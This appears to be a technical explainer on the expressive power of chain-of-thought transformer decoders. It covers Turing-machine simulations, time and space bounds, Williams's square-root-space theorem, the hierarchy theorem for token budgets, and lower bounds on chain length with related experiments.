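The inner products with the hashes of cells 1, 2, 3 and 5 are 0.857, 0.976, 0.997 and 0.999. For cell 4 the inner product is exactly 1, and two earlier tokens record a write there. Step 4 wrote 0 and step 6 wrote x. The penalty lowers the score of step 4's token, at position 9, by about 0.000014, and the score of step 6's token, at position 11, by only about 0.000005. Step 6's token therefore has the highest score, and hard attention gives it all the weight, however small its lead. Softmax would split the weight almost evenly between the two. The decoder reads x. The latest token supplies the state, *carry 1*, and the transition table gives (check 1, x, left).

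If the decoder had used step 4 instead, it would have read a 0 that the machine had already crossed off, and the simulation would have gone wrong.

The token count depends on which machine the decoder simulates. For a palindrome of 1,000 symbols, simulating this machine takes about 500,000 tokens, and simulating the one with a work tape takes about 3,000. The decoder that compares pairs directly needs 500. The theorem guarantees that a decoder needs at most a constant factor more tokens than the best Turing machine needs steps, but a decoder that doesn't simulate a machine may need far fewer.

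### What the proof assumes

The decoder uses averaging hard attention, spreading the weight evenly to average the moves and concentrating it on one token to look up a symbol.

The masking is strict, so position i can attend only to positions up to i − 1. Standard decoders also let a token attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal need strict masking for Turing machines but not for finite automata.

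Merrill and Sabharwal use a variant of layer normalisation that they call projected pre-norm. Many current transformers normalise the whole vector at the start of each attention or feed-forward block. For the hash, the network has to normalise four particular numbers without the rest of the vector affecting the result. With projected pre-norm, the network can first multiply the vector by a matrix that picks out those four numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal credit David Chiang with noticing that an earlier version of the paper did not match standard pre-norm. Some steps of the proof normalise several projections at once, and Chiang showed that k + 1 layers with projected pre-norm are enough to do this for k projections.

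The transformer uses logarithmic precision, as in the definition of CoT(t(n)). Since t(n) is at most polynomial in n, the number of bits is at most a constant multiple of log n.

The proof doesn't need positional encodings, because the decoder can compute 1/i by attending to the start marker. Even the marker is optional if the network can recognize the first token some other way.

Because hard attention, strict masking and projected pre-norm all depart from the usual design, the theorem does not directly describe the transformers in use.

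### The earlier proof with an encoder

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) had already used the idea of recovering a tape from past moves to show that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gives a fuller account. Like the original 2017 design, their transformer has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which then produces one output per machine step while attending to both the encoder's results and its own earlier outputs.

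The simulated machine has one tape. Each output contains the state, the symbol under the head and the previous move, so the decoder's first layer can apply the transition table. The second layer averages the moves to find the next head position, and the third looks up the symbol there for the next output. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for any machine. Each vector has 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of symbols, so a machine with eight states and four symbols needs 43.

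Pérez and colleagues also have to compare cells without knowing their numbers exactly, but they do it without a hash. They choose queries and keys whose dot product is

εᵢεⱼ · (c − cⱼ + εᵢεⱼ/3)

where c is the cell the head will read next, cⱼ is the cell it was on at step j, and εᵢ = 1/(i + 1). The score is minus the absolute value of this product, so attention selects the step for which the product is closest to zero. If the cells differ, the absolute value is at least 2εᵢ²/3. If they are the same, only (εᵢεⱼ)²/3 is left, which is at most εᵢ²/3. A visit to the right cell therefore always beats a visit to a wrong one. The remaining term also breaks ties, because εⱼ gets smaller as j grows and the latest visit comes closest to zero.

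This is neater than a separate penalty, but it relies on a score that standard transformers don't use, since they use the dot product itself. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation and gives each position i a vector containing i, 1/i and 1/i². Merrill and Sabharwal object that a transformer with layer normalisation cannot represent a number like i, which grows without limit.

Pérez and colleagues state their main theorem for numbers of arbitrary precision, but add that about log T(n) bits of precision and at most T(n) outputs are enough to simulate a machine that runs for T(n) steps. Their proof therefore already simulated a machine with one output per step. Merrill and Sabharwal later removed the encoder, the special score and the special position vectors, and made the construction work with layer normalisation, but they had to assume strict masking and projected pre-norm.

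They also allow several tapes, whereas the earlier theorem, as stated, covers only one-tape machines. The number of tapes greatly affects the token count for problems such as palindromes.

The lecture by Chiang and colleagues shows that a decoder without an encoder can also manage with ordinary masking and no hash, if its position vectors contain 1/(i + 1), 1, i and i². It first recovers the cell number h from h/(i + 1) with an extra lookup. Position j gets the score

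(2hj − j²)/(i + 1)

which is highest at j = h. To find a symbol, the decoder then scores an earlier write on cell g as 2hg − g². This equals h² − (h − g)², so a wrong cell always scores at least 1 less than the right one. A bonus of j/(2(i + 1)), which is never more than ½, favours the latest visit. The gap between cells no longer shrinks as the run gets longer, but the vectors must hold numbers as large as i², which Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids.

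*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* avoids both tiny gaps and large numbers by writing positions in binary. Its decoder also produces one token per machine step, but at regular intervals it adds a block of tokens that spells out every head position bit by bit. It finds a head's current position by starting from the last such block and adding the later moves one layer at a time. It then finds the latest write by binary search, which again takes one layer per bit. The extra blocks increase the number of tokens by only a constant factor, but the network's depth has to grow with the length of the run because of these additional layers.

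## How much time and space does a Turing machine need to imitate a transformer?

A decoder can reproduce a Turing machine's run with one token per step, so t(n) tokens let it do at least as much as a Turing machine does in t(n) steps. To limit how much more it can do, Merrill and Sabharwal reverse the roles and have a multi-tape Turing machine imitate the decoder. They prove one bound on time and one on space:

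CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(n² + t(n)²), up to logarithmic factors

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Both bounds hold for ordinary masking and layer normalisation as well as for the variants that the one-token-per-step construction needs. They also hold for every choice of weights, so a trained model that fits the definitions cannot exceed them. The construction, by contrast, only shows that suitable weights exist.

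### The time bound

The Turing machine keeps a cache of keys and values, with one tape for the keys and one for the values of each attention head in each layer. When it processes a new position, it computes that position's query, key and value and appends the key and value to their tapes. It then sweeps along both tapes, and for each earlier position it computes the score, multiplies the value by the resulting weight and adds the product to a running sum. With averaging hard attention, it stores the highest score so far and restarts the sum whenever it finds a higher one. After the sweep, it divides the sum by the total weight, applies the feed-forward network and moves on to the next layer.

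For each of the n + t(n) positions, the machine sweeps over at most n + t(n) pairs of keys and values. It therefore processes at most (n + t(n))² pairs in total, which is no more than 2n² + 2t(n)². Each pair requires a few additions and multiplications of numbers with about log(n + t(n)) bits. Multiplying two p-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about p² steps, so this arithmetic contributes the logarithmic factors in the time bound. The numbers of layers, heads and vector entries are fixed, so they contribute only a constant factor.

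In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens in and 10,000 out, each head in each layer compares 60,494,500 pairs. If the numbers have 14 bits, just enough to store a position, doing one multiplication per pair alone takes about 12 billion steps.

The time is quadratic because the machine must go through all the earlier text for every new token. Masking lets each position attend only to earlier ones, so its keys and values never change and the machine can store them. If every position could attend to every other, a new token would change the vectors at all earlier positions. The machine would then have to repeat the quadratic computation for each token, making the total time cubic.

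The bound is for the worst case, and many decoders need much less. For example, a decoder might imitate a Turing machine that finishes in a million steps. Imitating that decoder by the general method would take at least a trillion steps, but running the original machine would be enough.

### The space bound

The cache takes up about (n + t(n)) · log(n + t(n)) cells, which is more than the space bound allows. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore discard it and store only the tokens that the decoder has written. The vocabulary is finite, so t(n) tokens fit into a constant multiple of t(n) cells. The input stays on its read-only tape and doesn't count toward the space used.

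To find the next token, the machine recomputes everything else from the text. One run of the decoder is a TC0 computation, and every problem in TC0 is in L, so about log(n + t(n)) cells of workspace are enough. The machine then erases this workspace, appends the new token and starts again.

The workspace can be this small because the machine can recompute vectors instead of storing them. To compute a vector in the top layer, it goes through the earlier positions one at a time, keeping a counter for the position and a running sum for each entry of the vector. When it needs a vector from the layer below, it computes that vector the same way, uses it and discards it. At any moment it holds only a counter and a few sums per layer, each about log(n + t(n)) bits long, and the number of layers is fixed.

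This method is extremely slow. With 32 layers and 11,000 tokens of text, the machine would return to the bottom layer more than 10⁹⁰ times to produce one token. The simulation that saves space therefore does not meet the time bound, which comes from a different simulation. But if t(n) is at least n, the version with a cache uses about t(n) log t(n) cells, only a logarithmic factor more than the version without one. Discarding the cache saves much more space when a decoder reads a long input and writes few tokens.

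### Four token budgets

Together with the one-token-per-step construction, the bounds show how a decoder's abilities grow with its budget.

| Tokens written | Problems it can certainly solve | Limit on what it can solve | More than with no tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | TC0 | – |
| About log n | – | TC0 | No example known |
| About n | TIME(n), including all regular languages | SPACE(n), and time n² up to logarithmic factors | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
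| Polynomial in n | P | P | Yes, without any conjecture |

A decoder that writes no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC0, because its fixed number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth. With constant precision, the limit drops to AC0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers whose vectors may grow polynomially with the input can solve every problem in TC0, so the TC0 limit is essentially tight for them.

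Merrill and Sabharwal's space bound implies that decoders generating about log n intermediate tokens can solve only problems in L (logarithmic space). They left open whether such decoders could solve the hardest problems in L, though they knew of no concrete problem where so few tokens would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta have since lowered the limit to TC0, the same as for decoders that generate no intermediate tokens.

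A constant-depth circuit can simulate a decoder that writes logarithmically many tokens, because for any fixed vocabulary the number of possible texts is polynomial in the input length n. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, there are 4^(log₂ n) = n² possible texts of log₂ n tokens, or about a million for an input of length 1,000. The circuit checks all these texts in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the decoder would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs its last token. Each check is a TC0 computation, so the whole circuit still has constant depth. If TC0 differs from L, logarithmically many tokens are therefore not enough for the hardest problems in L.

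With linearly many tokens, a decoder can carry out any linear-time computation of a multi-tape Turing machine. It can therefore recognise every regular language, meaning every language that a finite automaton can recognise. The space bound implies that the decoder can recognise only languages in SPACE(n). These are all context-sensitive, meaning that a nondeterministic Turing machine can recognise them in linear space.

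The context-free languages lie between the regular and the context-sensitive languages, and their grammars can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. Decoders with linearly many tokens can recognise some of them, including the palindromes. The time bound implies that these decoders can recognise every context-free language only if a Turing machine can do so in about n² steps. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Valiant's 1975 algorithm as the fastest known. It runs in about n^ω time, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations).

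In 2023 it was still possible that ω equals 2, which would have let Valiant's method remove this obstacle. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's algorithm for multiplying matrices in n^(2.25+ε) steps among the results of October 2026. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. Faster matrix multiplication therefore cannot bring Valiant's method down to n². A recogniser that avoids matrix multiplication might still reach n², so it remains open whether linearly many tokens are enough for every context-free language.

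With polynomially many tokens, the gap between t(n) and t(n)² no longer matters, and decoders can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this is the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for polynomially many steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

Several of the differences between these budgets depend on unproved conjectures. For simulating automata, the conjecture is TC0 ≠ NC1. Logarithmically many tokens are too few to decide directed graph connectivity only if TC0 ≠ NL, and too few to solve systems of linear equations only if TC0 ≠ P.

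The time bound also shows, without relying on a conjecture, that a decoder can solve more problems with n³ tokens than with linearly many. A decoder that writes at most linearly many tokens solves only problems that a Turing machine can solve in n² steps, up to logarithmic factors. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not that quickly, and a decoder can solve them with n³ tokens. This doesn't settle whether TC0 equals P, because TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size, while a fixed decoder that answers immediately does only about n² work.

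### Why the bounds seemed nearly tight

Merrill and Sabharwal call their lower bound on time and their upper bound on space "fairly tight". For budgets of at least log n tokens, the two results place CoT between a time class and a space class:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n))

Improving either inclusion would therefore imply a result about Turing machines alone. Suppose a Turing machine could imitate any decoder that writes t tokens using only t^0.9 cells. A decoder can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens, so a second Turing machine could imitate that decoder in t^0.9 cells. Every Turing machine computation of t steps could then be done in t^0.9 cells.

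In 2023 nobody knew how to save that much space. The best general result was Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant's (1977) theorem that any t-step run of a multi-tape machine can be simulated in about t/log t cells. They divided the run into blocks and stored the results of only some blocks at a time, recomputing the others when needed. A simulation of decoders in less space than t/log t would have improved on their theorem.

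The same reasoning applies to the lower bound. If decoders could reproduce T steps with only t tokens, then by the space bound those T steps would fit into about t cells. This would improve on Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant's result if t were smaller than T/log T, or equivalently if T were larger than about t log t.

So in 2023, improving either bound by more than a factor of log t would have required a breakthrough on the relation between time and space. The argument shows that better bounds would be hard to prove, but not whether they are true.

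### Williams's theorem

The breakthrough came from another direction. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that for every t(n) ≥ n

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(√(t(n) log t(n)))

Leaving out constant factors, a run of a million steps takes about 50,000 cells by the older theorem and about 4,500 by Williams's.

Williams starts with a technique from the 1977 proof. He divides the run into time blocks of b steps and each tape into blocks of b cells, and adjusts the machine so that its heads cross from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block. The adjusted machine uses one extra tape and is slower by a constant factor. Computing a time block requires the state at the end of the previous time block and the most recent contents of the tape blocks under the heads. A decoder that simulates a Turing machine looks up the same information for single cells. Williams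 also finds the head positions as the decoder does, by adding up earlier moves.

Tracing these dependencies back from the last time block produces a tree with about t/b levels. Each node has a constant number of children and stands for a value of about b bits. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps a few of these values for every level, which takes about (t/b) · b = t cells and saves nothing. Cook and Mertz had found a much better algorithm in 2024. It needs only about

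b + (t/b) · log b

cells, because each additional level costs about log b cells instead of b. With b = √(t log t), both terms are of order √(t log t), which gives the theorem.

The head movements between tape blocks are not known in advance, so the machine tries every possible sequence of them. Writing down a sequence takes only a few bits per time block, and a wrong sequence produces an error that reaches the root of the tree. Trying them all takes a great deal of time, and the simulation does not maintain the original time bound, according to *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* in Communications of the ACM.

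### What the theorem changes for decoders

Williams's theorem changes both barriers that Merrill and Sabharwal derived from the older theorem. The table shows how far each bound could now improve before the improvement would imply a new theorem about time and space.

| | Barrier from Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant | Barrier from Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Space needed to imitate t tokens | t/log t | √(t log t) |
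| Turing machine steps that t tokens can reproduce | t log t | about t²/log t |

The last entry follows from the same argument as before. If t tokens could reproduce T steps, then T steps would fit into about t cells. This now improves on the best known result only if t is smaller than √(T log T), or equivalently, if t² is smaller than T log T. For T = t²/log t, log T is slightly less than 2 log t, so T log T is about 2t², which equals t² up to a constant factor.

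The time hierarchy theorem sets an absolute limit slightly above this barrier. If a transformer with t tokens (with t at least n) could reproduce every computation of t^2.1 steps, then by the time bound, a Turing machine could finish all these computations in about t² steps, which the theorem rules out.

Another obstacle remains near t log t. It involves alternating machines, an idealised model of parallel computation in which a machine can try many possibilities and check many conditions at once. Such a machine can guess all t tokens of a decoder's text and then check them in parallel, as in the argument for logarithmically many tokens. For t ≥ n this takes time proportional to t. So if decoders could reproduce T steps with t tokens, alternating machines could reproduce those steps in time of order t. The best simulation of this kind that Williams cites, by Dymond and Tompa in 1985, takes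 time T/log T. Reproducing many more than t log t steps with t tokens would improve on it, so Merrill and Sabharwal's warning about the lower bound still applies, but for a different reason.

One might hope to improve the space bound by applying Williams's theorem to the Turing machine that imitates a decoder. For t ≥ n, that machine runs for T = t² · (log t)ᵏ steps, for some constant k. The logarithm of T is about 2 log t, so the space comes to

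√(T log T) ≈ √2 · t · (log t)^((k+1)/2)

This is t multiplied by a power of log t, slightly worse than the space bound Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved. When t is smaller than n, the result is even worse, because the n² term in the running time leads to about n cells instead of t + log n. Williams's theorem would help only with a faster simulation. For example, if a Turing machine could imitate t tokens in t^1.8 steps, about t^0.9 cells would be enough.

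Williams's method is also hard to apply directly to a decoder. He could not extend it to machines with arbitrary random access to memory, because a block of steps may then depend on so many earlier blocks that the dependency graph takes too much space to store. A decoder has the same problem, since each token can depend on all the tokens before it.

In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announces joint work on this question with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond multi-tape machines. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a simulation in space that grows as the two-fifths power of the running time, but only for machines with one tape. It therefore does not change the barriers for decoders, which concern machines with several tapes.

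### Is the square necessary?

The one-token-per-step construction and the time bound leave a quadratic gap. By the time hierarchy theorem, TIME(t(n)) is strictly smaller than TIME(t(n)²), so CoT(t(n)) cannot equal both, and nobody has determined where it lies between them.

The main evidence for the square came from research on attention itself. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that self-attention takes quadratic time, even to approximate, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each offering up to k alternatives. Checking all assignments of v variables takes about 2^v steps. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

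The orthogonal vectors problem links SETH to attention. The problem is to decide whether a collection of vectors of zeros and ones contains two whose inner product is 0. A k-SAT problem with v variables can be converted to this form by splitting the variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(v/2) possible assignments. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors from different halves have inner product 0 exactly when the two assignments together satisfy every clause. An algorithm that finds such a pair in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95v) steps, which SETH rules out for large k. Attention also computes inner products between N queries and N keys, so a fast enough attention algorithm could find the pair.

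*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the entries in the queries and keys. The result applies when each query and key has about log n entries and the error must be very small. If the entries are much smaller than √(log n), an algorithm can compute the approximation in nearly linear time. If they reach a constant multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can do so in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0, assuming SETH.

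In October 2026 OpenAI refuted SETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for k-SAT. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(v log log v / √(log v)))

The exponent grows more slowly than v, so for every ε > 0 the algorithm takes less than 2^(εv) time once v is large enough. The attention results that assumed SETH no longer provide evidence that quadratic time is necessary. Alman and Song's fast algorithm for small entries is unaffected because it doesn't assume SETH.

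Fortnow points out that the consequences of SETH may still be true. The reduction only goes from k-SAT to orthogonal vectors, so a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't automatically give one for orthogonal vectors or attention. If researchers directly assume that solving orthogonal vectors takes quadratic time, the lower bounds for attention that rely on this problem still follow, but researchers no longer have the main independent reason to believe that assumption.

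Even before the refutation, these results did not quite apply to the decoders in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. The results require vectors whose length grows with the text, even if only logarithmically, whereas a fixed decoder has vectors of fixed length. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes less than quadratic time when the number of entries per head is constant, even if the entries have large values.

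Their algorithm doesn't immediately improve the time bound either. It receives all queries at once, but a decoder's next query depends on the token it has just written. It also relies on random access to memory, while a multi-tape machine must move its heads one cell at a time. The attention results therefore don't settle whether simulating a fixed decoder requires quadratic time.

Another lower bound applies to very wide transformers. If the vectors have as many entries as the text has tokens, N, computing one attention head takes about N^ω arithmetic operations, provided that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is greater than 2. The exact value of ω is unknown. It lies between 2 and about 2.37, and nobody has proved that it exceeds 2. The input to such a head already contains about N² numbers, so the result does not help bound the time for decoders of fixed width.

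To prove that imitating a fixed decoder takes quadratic time, one would have to find a problem that a decoder can solve with t tokens but no multi-tape Turing machine can solve in, say, t^1.9 steps. Lower bounds of this size are rare. Williams used his theorem to show that some problems solvable in n cells require at least n^(2−ε) steps for every ε > 0. His example is deciding whether a given Turing machine halts within a given amount of space. A decoder is unlikely to solve this problem with linearly many tokens, because a Turing machine could then imitate the decoder and solve every problem in SPACE(n) in about n² steps, and P would equal PSPACE.

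## Does a longer chain of thought always allow more problems to be solved?

With t tokens, a decoder can do everything a multi-tape Turing machine does in t steps, and a Turing machine can imitate the decoder in about t² steps. By themselves, these two simulations don't show that a slightly larger token budget helps. For example, they don't reveal any problem that decoders can solve with n² tokens but not with n. Le and colleagues proved that such problems exist. For every reasonable budget r(n) of at least n and every ε > 0,

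CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the second class includes every problem in the first and at least one more. Decoders can therefore solve more problems with n^1.01 tokens than with n.

### The diagonal argument for Turing machines

This result is modeled on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. In the usual form of the theorem, if t₂ grows faster than t₁ log t₁, and a Turing machine can compute t₂ quickly enough, then some problem can be solved in about t₂ steps but not in any constant multiple of t₁ steps.

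The proof builds a machine D that gives a different answer from every fast machine on at least one input. D's input w consists of the transition table of some machine M, followed by any number of filler symbols. D runs M on all of w, stopping after t₂(n) of D's own steps. If M has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers "no".

Suppose some machine M solved the same problem as D within a constant multiple of t₁ steps. Using the universal Turing machine described earlier, D can imitate M in a constant multiple of t₁ log t₁ steps. This is less than t₂(n) when w is long enough, and adding filler makes w as long as necessary. D therefore finishes imitating M and gives the opposite answer on w, so M doesn't solve the same problem as D.

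The argument requires a universal machine that can read the description of any other machine and run it with a known overhead. Le and colleagues point out that transformers have no natural equivalent. A decoder's weights can be written as a string, but it is unclear how a second decoder would read layers, attention heads and matrices from its input and run them. The second decoder could instead simulate a Turing machine that simulates the first, but this adds the quadratic overhead.

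### A coarse hierarchy

Le and colleagues begin with this indirect route. They round the time needed to imitate t tokens up to t³, which absorbs the logarithmic factors, and put the time hierarchy theorem between the two simulations:

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊊ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹)

Decoders can therefore solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. This is the argument used earlier to separate n³ tokens from n, with rounding added. Without the rounding, it works for every exponent above 2, but it can't separate t from t².

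### Padding the input

A budget depends on input length, so the same computation fits into a smaller budget if the input is longer. Complexity theorists use this in a technique called padding, which turns coarse separations into fine ones.

Take r(n) = n and ε = 1, and suppose that decoders could solve no more problems with n² tokens than with n, so that CoT(n) = CoT(n²). Le and colleagues show that n³ tokens would then allow no more problems to be solved either. Let L be any problem that a decoder T solves with n³ tokens. The padded problem L′ adds ⌊m^1.5⌋ stars after each input X of m symbols and keeps the same answer, so an input of 100 symbols becomes one of 1,100.

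A new decoder T′ solves L′ by ignoring the stars and running T on X. T′ uses 100³ = 1,000,000 tokens, which is less than the square of the padded length, 1,210,000. So L′ is in CoT(n²) and, by the assumption, also in CoT(n). This means some decoder S solves L′ with a constant multiple of 1,100 tokens.

A third decoder, R, uses S to solve the original problem. It receives X without stars, begins its chain of thought by writing the 1,000 stars, and then continues as S would. If the constant is 1, R writes 2,100 tokens, compared with a million for T. In general, R writes on the order of m^1.5 tokens, which is within the limit of m². Every problem in CoT(n³) is therefore in CoT(n²), and so in CoT(n).

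Repeating the argument from CoT(n) = CoT(n³) gives CoT(n) = CoT(n⁵) in the second round and CoT(n) = CoT(n⁹) in the third, which contradicts the coarse hierarchy. The assumption is therefore false, and more problems can be solved with n² tokens than with n. Each round doubles the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, so smaller values of ε only require more rounds, and ten are enough when starting from n^1.01.

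Most of the proof is about building T′ and R, because attention covers the whole text, including the stars, which would disturb it. T′ adds a very large negative number to the score whenever a new token would attend to a star. T computes its first new token at the last symbol of X, but in the padded text that token comes after the last star, so T′ also has an extra attention head that copies the finished vector from the last symbol of X to the last star.

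T′ must also reject inputs with the wrong number of stars. To count them, an attention head spreads its weight evenly over all the stars. The value is 1 at the end of the input and 0 everywhere else, so the head outputs 1 divided by the number of stars. The feed-forward network then compares this output with the correct value.

Until the padding is complete, R writes stars in place of the tokens S would write. It can determine when to stop because its position vectors contain the current position, the input length m and the number of stars. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction doesn't need such information.

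The theorem requires a budget that never decreases, grows without limit and is time-constructible. Its logarithm must also grow smoothly, which excludes budgets like 2^(2ⁿ). The proof assumes logarithmic precision and averaging hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) lists as an open question whether softmax transformers can recognise every language that transformers with averaging hard attention can.

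It is also unknown whether multiplying the token budget r(n) by a power of log r(n) is enough to solve more problems. It would be if a Turing machine could simulate r(n) tokens in r(n) steps, up to logarithmic factors, but nobody knows of such a simulation.

### Chains shorter than the input

Padding doesn't work for budgets below n, because R has to write the padding as part of its own chain. If the budget is √n and ε = 0.2, then for an input of 10,000 symbols R would have to write about 46,000 stars, but its own budget is only about 250 tokens. Le and colleagues expect a hierarchy for short chains too, but they leave the question open. For the shortest chains, extra length may not help at all, since decoders that write about log n tokens are still limited to TC0.

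Each additional token lets decoders with a single layer and hard attention solve something new, even if the chain is much shorter than the input. This follows from two results in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025). In the first, the decoder is given a list of n numbers between 1 and n. Starting from the first entry, it reads the number there, goes to the entry at that position, and continues for t jumps. It can make one jump per token, and if the list is long enough, it needs at least t tokens however many attention heads the layer has. The second result is that finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string of bits takes exactly k tokens.

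### Token counts for particular problems

The hierarchy theorem shows that harder problems exist, but not how many tokens a given problem requires. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the number of tokens for several well-known problems. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Problem | Tokens necessary | Tokens sufficient | A chain that works |
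|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones among N bits even (parity)? | N | N | The parity after each bit |
| Does a finite automaton accept a string of length N, if its language is outside AC0? | N | N | The automaton's states |
| What is the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers? | N | N log N | Fast multiplication using a Fourier transform |
| What is the median of N numbers? | N | N | The lower half of the numbers in increasing order |
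| Does a path join two points in a directed graph without cycles, with V points and E edges? | E log V | E log V | Breadth-first search |

E log V in the last row is about the length of the input in bits, so this bound is also linear. For automata whose languages are in AC0, no chain of thought is necessary.

The bound for graphs comes from parity. Each place in a bit string gets one point for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 0 connects each point to the next one of the same kind, and a 1 connects it to the next one of the other kind. A path from the first "even" point to the last "even" point exists exactly when the number of ones is even.

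All these bounds assume unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads. Amiri and colleagues prove the lower bounds even for decoders that are otherwise unrealistically powerful. Each input length may have its own decoder, the vectors and vocabulary may grow with the input, and the feed-forward networks may compute any function.

### How the proof works

The facts that every bit matters and that each attention head picks only one position are not enough to prove the bound for parity, because the position a head picks can depend on the whole input. For instance, a single head can check whether all bits are 1 by searching for a 0, so the decoder needs no chain for this problem.

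Amiri and colleagues therefore show that setting some of the input bits can force every head to attend to a known position. They first set a small fraction of the bits so that each vector the decoder computes at an input position depends on at most c of the remaining bits. The number c depends on the layers, heads and input alphabet, but not on N. A random choice of bits has some chance of working, so a suitable choice exists.

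They then go through the chain token by token. For each attention head, they find the position that could reach the highest score and set the c or fewer bits its vector depends on so that it reaches this score. The head then attends to this position whatever the other bits are. With H heads in each of L layers, this sets at most c · H · L bits per token.

Suppose c · H · L is 40 and the first stage leaves 9,000 of 10,000 bits free. A chain of 200 tokens fixes at most another 8,000, so at least 1,000 bits stay free, and changing them can't change the chain or its answer. But flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the chain must give a wrong answer for some inputs. A correct chain therefore needs at least 225 tokens, and this minimum grows in proportion to N.

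Amiri and colleagues use a different argument to show that a long chain helps little with parity if its content is always the same. If a decoder writes only dots before its answer, the dots merely lengthen the input of a single run, which an AC0 circuit can simulate if the decoder uses unique hard attention. On average, an AC0 circuit has few input bits that would change its output if flipped, at most a power of the logarithm of the input's length. For parity, flipping any of the N bits changes the output, so the decoder needs more dots than any polynomial in N. About 2ᴺ dots are enough, because the decoder can use each dot to check whether the input equals one particular bit string, then look up the stored answer for the matching string.

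### The bounds depend on the kind of attention

The linear bound for parity doesn't apply to the decoders in the hierarchy theorem. With averaging hard attention, one head can compute the fraction of ones in the text. A second head can then use the layer-norm hash to find position k, where k is the number of ones. If the position vectors mark even and odd positions, the decoder can determine whether k is even or odd without a chain of thought.

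Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, instead assume a limit on how much information can move through the transformer. Wherever the text is cut in two, a new token may depend on the first part only through a fixed number of individual tokens and a summary with a fixed number of bits. Parity is easy under this rule because one bit of summary is enough, but majority is hard because the number of ones doesn't fit into a fixed number of bits. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that majority and graph reachability each take at least linearly many tokens.

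| Chain needed for n bits | Unique hard attention | Limited information flow | Averaging hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | About n | None | None |
| Majority | About n | At least about n | None |

The entry for majority under unique hard attention follows from Amiri and colleagues' general theorem, because fixing a tenth of the input bits can't determine which symbol has the majority.

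Amiri and colleagues defend their choice with evidence from training. Transformers may be able to express parity without a chain of thought, but in practice they struggle to learn it on long inputs. They also struggle to learn other problems where flipping almost any bit can change the answer. It is an open question whether another kind of attention allows short chains that a model can also learn.

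### Experiments

Amiri and colleagues trained small softmax transformers on these problems. On parity, with inputs of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded when the chain contained only every third intermediate parity, but they generally failed when it was much sparser. On multiplication of 8- to 16-bit numbers, models with the chain of about N log N tokens were more than 99.8% accurate, while models without a chain failed mainly on the middle digits. On graph reachability, models without a chain did better than guessing only on the smallest graphs.

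He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained transformers to multiply n elements of a finite group in order, a task that generalises parity. Models that wrote the running product after each element solved the task at every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers varied the number of steps in the chain, only models with n steps solved it.

Larger models also use more tokens on longer inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems of sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy on majority and reachability soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly linearly with problem size. But much of this length was unnecessary. The model still solved reachability almost perfectly at size 101 with internal reasoning switched off and a written chain of thought limited to 200 words,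 though limits of 50 and 100 words were too short.

These experiments are consistent with linear lower bounds, but they can't prove them for softmax attention. A model may write a long chain because it never learned a shorter one.

### Why the bounds for named problems stop at linear

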